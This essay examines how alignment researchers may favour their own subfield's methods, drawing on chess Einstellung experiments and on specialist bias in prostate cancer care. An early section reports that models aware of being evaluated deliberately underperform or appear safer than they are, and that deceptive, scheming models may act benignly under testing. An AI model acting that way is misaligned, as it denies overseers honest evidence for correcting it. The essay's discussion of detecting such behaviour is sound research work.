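# Countermeasures against the law of the hammer in AI alignment research

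## What is the law of the hammer, and how does it act on alignment researchers?

The law of the hammer is the tendency to frame problems so that the method one already knows looks like the answer. It can affect any profession with specialised tools. It is likely to affect AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, because researchers disagree about what the central problem is and nobody can yet test a proposed solution on the future systems that worry them most. Each subfield has its own methods, and a specialist who describes the whole alignment problem in one subfield's terms will tend to rank that subfield's work first. Researchers might correct this tendency by running joint studies with their opponents, deliberately attacking their own research agendas, and working for a time in another subfield. Funders might also correct it by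 scrutinising how a project would help with alignment.

### One risk, as three subfields describe it

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how models that detect a test can deliberately underperform or present themselves as safer than they are. The problem has grown with recent models. A researcher speaking in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of one training run. According to the forum overview *where we are on evaluation awareness*, testers of early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw so much evaluation awareness that they doubted they could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

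Evaluations researchers test models for dangerous properties, mostly by studying outward behaviour. Apollo Research (2026), which does this work, warns that a deceptive model could look benign under evaluation and act differently once deployed. It proposes giving external evaluators deeper access. Four months earlier, Apollo Research's *We Need A Science of Scheming* (2026) had called for research into whether larger-scale training would mitigate or worsen each cause of scheming (covert pursuit of goals the developers did not intend).

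Interpretability researchers study a model's internals, and those in the mechanistic branch try to reverse-engineer a neural network as one might a compiled program. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) is an interpretability paper that describes the same danger. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* proposes "white-box" methods, which read the model's internal representations, as a remedy. It argues that these methods can detect knowledge that a model holds but does not express, which a monitor limited to behaviour cannot, and concludes that the area needs significantly more research investment.

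Agent foundations, the theoretical branch, tries to work out what goals and agency are and what would make a powerful agent safe. Its nearest counterpart to these two statements comes from John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment*. His example is eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows even when the sensors its overseers rely on may mislead them) rather than evaluation awareness as such. He argues that in extreme cases, sensor tampering makes problems undetectable, so researchers can no longer find a fault, fix it and try again. He thinks the field lacks people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who can see a way to make progress on the problem where others see none.

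Each party is dealing with a system that shows its overseers what they want to see, and each proposes a remedy from its own specialty. The law of the hammer predicts this pattern, but it would also arise if each specialist simply knew more about the merits of one method. The specialties also overlap more than the maxim suggests, since the deeper access that Apollo wants includes white-box access, the kind of tool interpretability researchers use. By contrast, Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a reading of a model's internals, however well supported, will not move enough people to strong action unless it leads to behaviour that many humans can understand.

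Redwood works largely on AI control, the study of safeguards that work even if a model tries to get around them. Scalable oversight researchers develop ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check. Robustness researchers try to make models withstand deliberate attacks, including by other models. Governance researchers study rules and institutions that could constrain AI developers, for example how an international watchdog might detect a large training run.

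### Kaplan, Maslow and the water jars

In a 1962 speech to educational researchers, and later in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), the philosopher Abraham Kaplan described a small boy with a hammer who finds that everything needs pounding. Kaplan also put the idea more exactly: scientists tend to formulate problems so that the solution requires the techniques in which they are skilled. On this account, the bias enters when a researcher decides what the problem is, so even perfectly rigorous work can address the wrong question. The psychologist Abraham Maslow added the nail to the image in *The Psychology of Science* (1966), after recalling an automatic car wash that cleaned cars beautifully but treated anything else that entered it as a car.

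The warning had a reasonable reply from the start. Writing in 1963 about computer models of personality, Kenneth Colby accepted that the computer program might be his generation's hammer, but answered that somebody had to try it to find out whether it was useful.

Experimental psychologists had by then been producing a small version of the effect for two decades, under the German name *Einstellung*, or mental set. Abraham Luchins asked volunteers in 1942 to measure out quantities of water with jars of fixed sizes. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, give an example with jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100. One fills the largest jar, then pours off 21 units once and 3 units twice:

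127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Luchins first gave participants five problems that could all be solved by one method. The next problems could be solved by either that method or a shorter one. To get 20 from jars of 23, 49 and 3, for instance, the long method is 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 and the short one is 23 − 3. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80% of participants missed the short method. On a final problem that only the short method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a control group who had skipped the five introductory problems.

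The people in the jar experiment had practised on only five puzzles, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested for the same effect in experts, using strong chess players. They set up a position that could be won by a five-move "smothered mate", a pattern every good player knows, or by a less familiar mate in three. When asked for the shortest solution, half of the International Masters found it, along with 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters. The experimenters then moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and all of these players found the three-move line. The familiar idea had lowered their performance by about three standard deviations of playing strength, a gap at which the weaker player almost never wins a game.

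A further experiment, with an eye tracker, showed the cause. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that Candidate Masters who had spotted the smothered mate said they were now looking for a shorter solution. They sincerely believed this, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. The distraction continued even when the familiar solution no longer worked. Experts who saw the altered position after the original took 78 seconds to solve it, while comparable experts who had not seen the original took 37.

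Two findings from chess limit what one can infer about researchers. First, the effect is weaker in stronger players, so the chess evidence doesn't support the idea that more expertise always means more rigidity. Second, *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) found that when the familiar move was a blunder, all of the experts avoided it and gradually turned their attention elsewhere. Fixation persists where the usual method works tolerably well. This seems to me the uncomfortable part of the analogy for alignment, where a method can produce respectable papers for years without anyone learning whether it would work on the systems that matter.

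Similarly, an interpretability lead writes from experience in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it is "really, really easy to fool yourself" in research without an objective task to check the work against.

### Perception, motive and selection

The eye-tracking result describes a habit of perception. A researcher with this habit looks honestly for alternatives but does not see them, because the familiar method determines which features of the problem stand out. This can happen without any personal stake in the method, as it did with the chess players, whose careers did not depend on the smothered mate.

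Alignment researchers often do have a personal stake in their method, and motivated reasoning can then produce the same pattern. Their reputation, team, salary and the value of years of training may all depend on one agenda being important. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a write-up of 17 interviews from 2023 and early 2024, the campaigner Holly Elmore accused people in the field of persuading themselves that the best way to save the world was the work they enjoyed. She thought this explained why people generally wanted the solution to be technical. She was judging other people's motives as an outsider, and the interviews don't test her claim.

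Selection can fill a subfield with people who favour its methods even if none of them has made an error of judgment. If people who already believe in interpretability become interpretability researchers, a poll will find that they rate it highly, but they would have done so on the day they arrived. Wentworth adds an argument about who stays. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a scalable oversight method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. He gets toy results that he can show people, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Because progress on something is easy to measure but its effect on humanity's survival is not, the field gradually fills with people like Bob.

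Wentworth calls this "streetlighting", after the drunk who looks for his keys where the light is. The selection argument is plausible even to a reader who rejects his low opinion of current research, and he concedes that under the model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. His essay assumes that most of the field is streetlighting, and he openly declines to defend that premise there. He also thinks selection doesn't explain everything, so he adds a third character, Carol, who glimpses the hardest part of a problem, sees no way to approach it, and flinches back to something easier. She rationalises the choice afterwards, and if someone argues her out of one rationalisation she will find another. His own remedy invites some of the same suspicion, because he would recruit people with physicist-level skills and have them form a community mostly separate from the current field,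 which would also separate them from the colleagues most likely to disagree.

The three explanations make different predictions. If perception causes a researcher's preference for a method, the preference should grow with practice. If motive causes it, the preference should weaken when the researcher's job or grant no longer depends on the method. If selection alone causes it, the preference should be present from the start and change little. Nobody appears to have followed alignment researchers over time in a way that would distinguish these explanations, and in most careers the causes probably mix.

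Institutions can strengthen all of them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where funders, researchers and company staff often share offices, friends and partners. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder. A close-knit group of donors with similar commitments pays for much of the training of new researchers. According to the article, research in such a setting concentrates in a few areas when it should be more diverse.

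Its main example is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. The academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described the incentives more cheerfully: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Neither remark provides measurements, and the article also reports advantages. People who know each other can share results quickly, while Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. But a newcomer who learns one method, from a mentor who uses it, on a grant from someone who favours it, has few chances to hear a good argument against it.

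### Do alignment researchers rank their own specialty first?

No known survey compares alignment researchers' subfields with how they rank subfields. The claim that they rank their own first therefore rests on anecdote, analogy with other professions (such as physicians' preference for the treatments they provide), and surveys on closely related questions.

The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* come closest in substance, since each participant said which research direction would reduce existential risk the most. Mechanistic interpretability got six votes and two negative ones, while black-box evaluations and governance got four each. Some answers fit the law of the hammer, such as that of Gillian Hadfield, who named building "normatively competent" systems, able to infer a society's rules from observation, and was running experiments on that. Among the others that fit badly was that of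 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who put interpretability only in the "big if true" category. Evan Hubinger held that interpretability was the only way to rule out deception completely, but he also gave a reason for changing priorities. He defended the theoretical work of earlier years and said that the best work was now all empirical because models had become good enough to experiment on. The sample was small and deliberately varied, it included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a historic centre of agent foundations, and the write-up does not tabulate answers by specialty.

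*Expert Survey* (2025), a larger survey, scored research areas by multiplying importance by tractability, and six of the ten most promising approaches concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Its 53 respondents had 105 areas to cover, and some of the top areas seem to have had as few as four raters. With so few raters, two or three specialists scoring their own field could have moved it a long way up the list. Without a breakdown by field, it is unclear whether this happened.

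For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, AE Studio asked about 125 alignment researchers for their own views and their guesses about the community's. They overestimated how much their colleagues valued high intelligence, but predicted rather well which research directions the community considered more promising. So a researcher who puts an unpopular subfield first probably knows that most colleagues disagree, and ignorance of their opinions is a poor explanation for the choice. A more recent set of polls, *what is the alignment community thinking*, began with a named panel of 14, most of them focused on risks of extreme suffering. That group is too small and specialized to represent the field.

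A useful survey would compare how a subfield's members rate it with how everyone else does, and would include both newcomers and veterans. It would also ask separately which subfield matters most and where each respondent should work. If five subfields each rank themselves as the most important, at least four are mistaken. But the right place to work can differ for every researcher, since comparative advantage is a good reason to stay in a specialty even if one doesn't think it is the most important.

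### What the four practices could reach

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree run a study together, and agree on the test and what each result would mean before they see the outcome. For example, an interpretability researcher and an evaluations researcher might agree in advance on what would count as catching a model that hides its behaviour from tests. This could counter biased perception, because each looks for evidence the other might overlook, and motivated reasoning, because the prior agreement makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. It does little about selection, because the participants have already entered the field and stayed.

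Red-teaming one's own agenda means searching for the strongest reasons to abandon or change it. A team might write the case against its own programme, or name in advance the finding that would end it. This is meant to counter motivated reasoning by making it part of the job to find flaws. It affects selection only when someone actually leaves. It may work less well when a researcher does it alone, because the chess players also believed they were searching for alternatives, and outside critics would help with that.

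Rotation is a period of real work in another subfield, either before specialising or in the middle of a career. It is meant to let people compare methods from experience. Early rotation could affect selection into a subfield by letting people try more than one before they choose, and rotation at any stage could affect how researchers perceive problems. But rotation may not make people more flexible. In a 1990 study described by Bilalić and colleagues, Pertti Saariluoma gave chess players a position with a familiar mate and two shorter ones, and ten of twelve missed both of the shorter ones. He then had half of the players practise one short solution and half the other. When they saw the position again, each group found the solution it had just practised and overlooked the other. A researcher who rotates may likewise return with a second method to overuse.

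In a theory-of-change review, funders ask applicants to explain step by step how their research would lead to its intended outcome. The funders then examine the weak steps and can make funding depend on the answers. Of the four practices, this one affects selection most directly, because grants determine whether Bob carries on and whether Alice can afford to spend longer on a hard problem. It could reduce or worsen motivated reasoning, since an applicant whose salary depends on a persuasive story has a strong incentive to believe it. Reviewers who learned the same methods in the same circle as the applicants may also share their blind spots.

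## How could one tell that a countermeasure has changed researchers' priorities?

A countermeasure against the law of the hammer could change what a researcher believes, what she says matters most (her stated priority), or how she spends her time and money (her allocation). One of these often changes without the others, so a change in one is weak evidence that the others have changed.

### Belief, stated priority and allocation

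Beliefs are easiest to compare when a researcher puts probabilities on questions that events will settle. An interpretability researcher might estimate the chance that, by the end of next year, a white-box method will expose a planted deception that behavioural tests missed. If her estimate falls from 70% to 40% after she red-teams her agenda, her belief has changed. Once the outcome is known, one can check whether her belief improved by squaring the gap between each estimate and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better. If the method succeeds, the 70% estimate scores 0.09 and the 40% estimate scores 0.36. If it fails, they score 0.49 and 0.16.

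A ranked list records researchers' stated priorities, provided that everyone ranks the same items by the same standard. *Expert Survey* used an unusually precise standard, asking whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and whether another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The answers show that people can believe an area is very important without giving it a high priority. The four people who rated access control and interface hardening, a kind of security work, gave it 4.75 out of 5 for importance, slightly more than evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities received. But they doubted that the extra money would achieve much, so the area's combined score was about 13, compared with 20 for the evaluations.

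The survey's organisers collected the answers anonymously, so nobody can check whether respondents favoured their own areas. The organisers also encouraged people to rate only the areas they knew. To detect the law of the hammer, a survey would need a list of areas short enough for every respondent to rank all of them.

Allocation can be measured as the share of a team's projects, new hires or computing power that goes to each direction. Someone has to define the total and the period first, or even insiders may be unable to say exactly how far an allocation falls short of a stated priority. OpenAI, for example, pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to that.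 One of them said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until a large final instalment.

A change in intentions usually produces a smaller change in behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change*, pooled 47 experiments that had changed what people intended to do. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. Those experiments tested theories from social and health psychology. What a researcher works on also depends on employers and funders, so a change in her intentions may affect her work even less.

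### When staying put is the right choice

A researcher who never changes direction may still have judged well. Suppose her present direction is worth 10 units a year and another is worth 14, but she would lose 40% of the 14 in each of the first two years while she learns. She would produce 8.4 units a year for those two years and 14 a year afterwards. These numbers are invented, though economists have measured the real costs of changing field.

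| | Over two years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, at the true value of 10 a year | 20 | 50 |
| Move | 16.8 | 58.8 |
| Stay, if she wrongly values it at 14 a year | 28 | 70 |

She should move if she is planning for five years but stay if she is planning for two, and the choices break even at 2.8 years. If she overrates her old direction at 14 units a year, staying looks better over any period, because she sees a drawback to moving and no gain. A much smaller error would also mislead her over five years, since staying looks better once she rates her old direction above 11.76 units a year, which is about 18% too high.

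With a two-year horizon, a clear-sighted researcher and a biased one would both stay, so an observer who sees her stay can't tell whether she is biased. Short AI timelines strengthen the case for staying because they leave less time to benefit from retraining. In 2025 *Expert Survey* noted that heads of leading AI companies had suggested human-level systems could arrive within two to five years, a range that includes the break-even point. If she thinks her work will matter for either two years or five, she should stay only if she gives two years a probability above about 73%. She could also use short timelines as an excuse to stay, so it would be wise to ask for her timeline before mentioning a move.

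### The comparative-advantage objection

Defenders of specialisation can add that a good interpretability researcher has years of practice, working code, trusted collaborators and a sense of which results look wrong, and that most of this loses value when she changes fields. Where she can contribute most also depends on what other researchers are doing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Ann would produce 12 units of useful work in evaluations and 10 in interpretability, while Ben would produce 11 and 4. If the field needs one person in each, it gets 21 units with Ann in interpretability and Ben in evaluations, but only 16 if they swap. Ann should therefore stay in interpretability, even though she is better than Ben at evaluations and would produce more there herself.

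Another argument is that nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, so the field benefits when some people work hard on each one, including those that most colleagues think unlikely to succeed. If everybody followed the same ranking of subfields, they would crowd into a few of them, where an extra person adds little. On this view, a practice that persuades many specialists to move could leave the field worse off even if its ranking is correct.

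The objection seems right about allocation, but it gives Ann no reason to rank interpretability first. One way to separate the two judgments is to ask her which subfield a talented newcomer with no prior training should join. If she would send every newcomer to her own subfield, the training she would lose by switching can't explain her answer.

It follows that checking whether researchers' choices track the evidence more closely is a better test of a countermeasure than counting how many of them move. An experiment with Brazilian local officials, mostly mayors, suggests how to measure this. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) first asked 764 officials how much an early-childhood programme would help in their own municipality. They then showed some of them the result of a randomly selected study and asked again. Officials changed their estimates more when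 the study was large, as they should, though probably by less than an ideal reasoner would have. About a quarter did not change them at all. The experimenters found little sign that officials discounted bad news, although their data could not rule it out. These officials had not built careers on the programmes they were judging, so the finding may not extend to people who have.

Alignment researchers could take a similar test, with summaries of strong and weak findings, some welcome to their own subfield and some unwelcome. If a countermeasure works, researchers who have been through it should respond more to the strength of a finding and less to whether they like it. It would count as a success if a specialist stayed with her own method after seeing strong evidence for it, and as a failure if many researchers changed direction because of one weak result.

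### Other reasons for a shift

Suppose a laboratory runs a red-teaming exercise in January, and by December its interpretability team has moved a third of its projects to evaluations. The exercise might have caused the change, but so might an important result published in June. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, changed course partly because of its own results. If the June result caused the change, the exercise contributed only if it made the team more responsive to that result.

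Money could explain the shift just as well, if a funder had begun to pay for evaluations. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) describes a survey of scientists in other fields who received rapid grants during the Covid-19 pandemic. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely. The question was hypothetical, but the figure suggests that a scientist's projects can be a poor guide to her priorities. Fashion is a less visible influence, since a team may start on evaluations simply because colleagues nearby have.

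A team's priorities can also change through turnover, without anyone changing their mind. If six of its ten members put interpretability first, and three of those six leave and are replaced by people who favor evaluations, support for interpretability falls from 60% to 30%. In August 2024, for example, Fortune (2024) listed eight people who had left OpenAI, including the cofounder John Schulman, after both leaders of the Superalignment team resigned in May. Surveys of the company's safety staff from before and after these departures would have covered different groups of people.

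Self-selection is harder to deal with, because researchers who volunteer to attack their own agendas are probably more open-minded than those who don't. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2020) shows how large the resulting bias can be. The trial recruited 4,834 employees of the University of Illinois and randomly chose 3,300 who could join a workplace health programme. In the year before the programme began, those who later took part already had medical costs $1,384 lower than those who did not. Anyone who simply compared the two groups would have credited the programme with that difference.

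Comparing participants with nonparticipants would also have suggested that the programme kept staff from leaving. The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, reports that 15.4% of nonparticipants left their jobs, against 7.2% of participants. When the researchers compared the randomly assigned groups instead, the figures were 12% and 10.8%. In the first year, they found no significant effect on 40 of the 42 outcomes they examined.

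### A study that could separate them

An adequate study would begin with researchers who all want to try the practice. Before it starts, each would give probabilities on a set of questions, rank the same list of subfields, and report how they divided their time and budget over the past year. The organisers would then randomly assign half of them to start at once and the other half to wait a year. New results, funding and fashion would affect both halves, and open-minded people should be equally common in each. The organisers would follow individuals rather than teams, so that researchers who change employer stay in the study.

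After a year, someone who doesn't know which half a researcher was in would check her allocation against project lists, hiring records and compute logs. Hjort and colleagues did something similar in a second experiment. They invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a session on research about reminder letters to taxpayers. Between 15 and 24 months later, they asked local officials, typically in the finance department, whether the municipality was sending such letters. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were sending them, and attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. One would like to know something close to this about alignment researchers, although sending letters is much easier than changing a research programme.

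The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills in four-day workshops, ran a small randomised trial in 2012. It chose not to run another for its next study because, as Keys explains in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, that would have meant finding people who wanted to come and then keeping them on a waiting list for a year. Keys instead compared participants' answers before the workshop with their answers a year later. They reported being more satisfied with their work and picking up useful techniques faster, but measures of cognitive bias, income and hours worked showed no significant change. Keys points out that people might have improved anyway, or might have signed up at an unusually low point and recovered. Choosing participants by lottery is less of a sacrifice when a programme has more good applicants than places, since it has to turn some away anyway.

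### How many researchers would it take?

Suppose that in a normal year 10% of researchers move a substantial part of their work to another subfield, and that a countermeasure would raise this to 20%. By the usual conventions, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. The number of people needed in each half is then roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)² = 196

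That makes 392 people at the end of the year. In Keys's study, 69% of those who answered the first survey also answered the second. At that rate, the organisers would have to start with about 570 people, and by a rough count technical AI safety had around 600 full-time researchers in 2025. Only about a tenth of the people invited to take part in *Expert Survey* did so. If the same share of those 600 took part, the study would have 60 people, 30 in each half, and could reliably detect only a very large effect, a rise from 10% to about 40%.

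Two further problems increase the number of participants needed. First, some people who win a place won't use it, and the organisers still have to count them, because dropping them would let self-selection back in. Only 38% of the invited mayors came to their session. At that rate, the average effect across everyone invited is 38% of the effect on those who attend, and the study needs about seven times as many people. Second, participants may influence their colleagues. Hjort and colleagues found that the session also changed the beliefs of the mayors' tax officials. Alignment researchers who share an office with participants might change their beliefs too, which would hide part of the effect. Drawing lots for whole teams would reduce this problem, but teammates tend to resemble each other, so each additional member adds less information.

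The most helpful improvement is to record the share of time each researcher gives to each subfield, rather than whether she moved, because this uses far more of the available information. If the practice shifted that share by 0.36 standard deviations, the average change in behaviour that Webb and Sheeran found, 121 people in each group would be enough to detect it. Adjusting for each person's allocation the year before could reduce this to about 62 per group, if one year's allocation predicts the next fairly well (a correlation of 0.7). Allowing for dropouts, the organisers would need about 180 volunteers in total. A programme that admitted 25 people a year and kept 25 more on a waiting list could reach that number in four intakes. The last follow-up would come four years after the start, so someone who expects her work to matter for only two years would have to choose before the result was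 known.

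## What has corrected specialists' bias in medicine?

Nobody appears to have run a trial of that kind on alignment researchers, so the closest evidence comes from professions where specialists' choices are easier to count. Medicine is useful because doctors who specialize in different treatments often advise the same patient. Researchers can record what each doctor recommends and which treatment the patient then has, and use these records to measure both the bias and the effect of any attempt to correct it.

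Much of this evidence concerns prostate cancer that has not spread beyond the gland. Urologists can remove the prostate, and radiation oncologists can irradiate it. A third option is active surveillance, in which doctors test the patient regularly and treat him only if the cancer progresses.

### Same patient, different advice

In 1998, Fowler, Collins and colleagues posted a questionnaire to a random sample of American specialists, and 504 urologists (64% of those asked) and 559 radiation oncologists (76%) replied. *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists* (2000) reports that, for men with moderately abnormal tumour cells and more than ten years to live, 93% of the urologists preferred surgery, while 72% of the radiation oncologists thought surgery and external radiation equally good. For most types of tumour, each group was significantly more likely to recommend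 its own treatment than the other's.

The two groups gave similar probabilities for complications and agreed that surgery was more likely to cause incontinence and sexual dysfunction, according to *Urologists and radiation oncologists agree on some aspects of prostate cancer treatment*, a summary by AHRQ, the federal agency that sponsored the survey. At the time of the survey, no trial had shown which treatment was better. A later trial found no difference in ten-year survival between surgery, radiation and monitoring, so on that measure the radiation oncologists had been closer to the truth.

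Both groups also tended to overlook watchful waiting, which leaves the cancer untreated unless it causes trouble. Fewer than 25% of either group would have recommended it to men with the least aggressive tumours, although such men appeared to have a normal life expectancy without aggressive treatment. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) now describes active surveillance as the preferred first strategy for suitable men with low-risk disease. Waiting was not the main tool of either specialty, and a dispute between two alignment subfields could similarly distract both from an option that belongs to neither.

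Doctors may answer a questionnaire differently from how they treat a patient, so Delaney, Sisco-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Two Specialists, Two Recommendations*, analysed recordings of real appointments with 108 men who had each seen both a urologist and a radiation oncologist. Urologists included surgery among their top recommendations for 79% of the men, and radiation oncologists did so for 57%. For radiation, the figures were 31% and 68%.

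The two sets of advice matched for only 33 men, or 30.6%. This low rate somewhat overstates the conflict, because Delaney and colleagues counted a match only when the top recommendations were identical. In 23 of the 75 mismatches, the urologist recommended surgery alone and the radiation oncologist considered surgery and radiation equally appropriate. In another 14, each doctor recommended only their own specialty's treatment. Thirty-five percent of the men ended up with a treatment that only one of their doctors had recommended.

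### Does it help to admit the bias?

An easy remedy would be for specialists to admit their bias so that listeners can allow for it. *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust* (Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel, 2016) examined this in recorded consultations and then in a randomised experiment. The recordings covered 219 men with prostate cancer at four veterans' hospitals, according to the University of Utah's *When doctors admit bias, patients are more likely to trust them* (2016). Surgeons admitted a bias towards surgery to 35 of the men, and 71% of those 35 chose surgery, compared with about a quarter of the other 184. The two groups' preferences had not differed significantly beforehand.

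Surgeons may have been more open with patients who were well suited to surgery, so the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect. In it, 447 men without prostate cancer watched an actor playing a surgeon describe surgery and radiation. For a randomly chosen group, he added, "Remember, I am a surgeon, so I know more about surgery than radiation," as quoted in *Disclosure of Specialty Bias Shown to Impact Treatment Outcomes* (2016), a medical news report reposted by health-1newsworld. Of the men who heard this, 74% chose surgery, compared with 64% of the others.

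The people who were warned had understood the warning, since 66% of them thought the surgeon was likely to be biased, compared with 40% of the others. Yet they trusted him slightly more, rating him 5.65 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.44 among the others. They were also no more likely to say they would see a radiation oncologist before deciding.

The actor's confession that he knew more about surgery also advertised his expertise, however. The University of Utah reports that disclosure made patients think their surgeons were more competent. A blunter admission, such as that surgeons recommend surgery too often, might have had a different effect.

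Disclosing a bias may also affect the specialist who discloses it. In the recorded consultations, surgeons who admitted their bias recommended surgery more strongly. In an article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Paradox of Disclosure* (2016), Sah calls these surgeons "more biased, not less" and suggests that they may have been compensating because they expected patients to discount their advice. Surgeons also gave stronger recommendations when they discussed the chance to consult another kind of specialist. But surgeons were not randomly assigned to disclose, and those who already felt strongly about surgery may have been more likely to mention their bias. In an interview, *Patients More Likely to Trust Physicians Who Disclose Bias* (2016), Sah said only that disclosure may have changed how the physicians behaved.

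An alignment researcher who prefaces a ranking with "I work on this, so I am biased" is saying something close to the actor's line. Colleagues in a rival subfield probably know enough to discount the ranking without the preface. A newcomer choosing what to study, or a donor without technical training, is more like the men in the experiment and may take the preface as a sign of honesty and expertise. The researcher may also feel free to argue harder after giving a warning. And researchers can only disclose biases they have noticed, which is a serious limit because people see bias more readily in others than in themselves (the bias blind spot).

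Disclosing one's specialty is still reasonable, but readers who don't know how far to adjust a ranking for it would learn more from a second ranking by someone in another subfield.

### Putting the specialists in one room

Some hospitals have the specialists see a patient together. In 2012, Aizer and colleagues published a study of 701 men with low-risk prostate cancer at three centres in Boston. According to NEJM Clinician, two thirds of the men saw specialists one at a time, while the rest went to clinics where urologists and radiation oncologists assessed them together, with medical oncologists, who treat cancer with drugs, also taking part. Of the men seen jointly, 43% chose active surveillance, against 22% of those who saw specialists separately. In a follow-up on men with very-low-risk cancer, for whom treatment is hardest to justify, Aizer, Paly and colleagues found a wider gap, with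 64% choosing surveillance after joint clinics and 30% after separate appointments (*Models of care and NCCN guideline adherence in very-low-risk prostate cancer*).

Neither study assigned men to clinics at random, so those who went to a joint clinic may already have been more willing to consider alternatives to surgery. *The effect of selection and referral biases*, a study from Ontario, notes that even a referral to a radiation oncologist depends partly on the tumour, the patient's age and health, and what he and his urologist prefer.

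Aizer and colleagues adjusted statistically for differences such as age, other illnesses and the extent of the cancer. One can see what this did by comparing odds, the number of men who chose surveillance divided by the number who did not. In the first study, the unadjusted odds ratio between the joint clinics and the separate appointments is:

(43 ÷ 57) ÷ (22 ÷ 78) ≈ 2.7

After adjustment, the ratio was 2.15 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 4.10), so recorded differences between the patients probably explain part of the gap. The true effect could be small or large. In the follow-up, adjustment barely changed the ratio of about 4.2. Adjustment cannot remove the influence of unrecorded attitudes.

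Later studies support the same conclusion but don't solve this problem. In *Patient and Context Factors in the Adoption of Active Surveillance*, 82% of 852 men with low-risk cancer chose surveillance, and a multidisciplinary discussion was associated with that choice. In *Multidisciplinary care and management selection in prostate cancer*, Aizer and Paly say only that joint clinics may minimise physicians' bias, and they call for more studies.

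Tumour boards, regular meetings at which specialists discuss cases and recommend treatment, allow a more direct comparison because researchers can record each patient's plan before the meeting and see whether it changes, rather than compare two groups of patients. An overview, *Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment* (2026), reports that discussion changed the treatment in 25.7% of 413 cases at a Brazilian hospital. In another study, a weekly board changed the plan in 40% of lung cancer cases and 26% of oesophageal cancer cases, and 97% of its recommendations were followed. These are large changes, but some may have nothing to do with specialty bias, such as when a radiologist reads a scan differently.

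It is harder to tell whether the new plans are better. The same overview cites a study of 13,722 Scottish women with breast cancer, in which the introduction of multidisciplinary care was associated with an 18% fall in deaths from the disease. But comparing patients whom a board discussed with those it didn't can be badly misleading. *Multidisciplinary team meetings improve survival in patients with esophageal cancer* (Lindblad, Jestin and colleagues, 2024) found that teams in Sweden had never discussed 20% of 6,837 patients. Patients in their eighties and those with the most advanced cancers were less likely to be discussed, and they would tend to die sooner either way.

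Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues (2026), in *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance*, reviewed 85 studies and concluded that good evidence on how well boards perform is still limited, partly because suitable comparison groups are lacking. Core specialists don't always attend, and doctors sometimes change a recommendation after the meeting, so fewer people make the final decision. In an ovarian cancer study described in the review, surgeons contributed less at busy centres, which had little time for discussion, and fewer patients there had surgery. If a specialist's silence can change a decision, a board may partly replace the bias of whoever sees the patient first with the bias of whoever speaks most. In a Brazilian survey of 206 professionals, 91.6% believed that boards improved outcomes, but 21.1% of the physicians said they hesitated to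 give their opinions.

### Changing a decision without changing a specialist

A joint clinic could double the use of surveillance without changing any of its doctors' opinions. The urologist may still prefer surgery, but the patient hears the arguments for other options before he chooses. Aizer and colleagues measured patients' choices, so their results don't show whether the specialists changed their minds.

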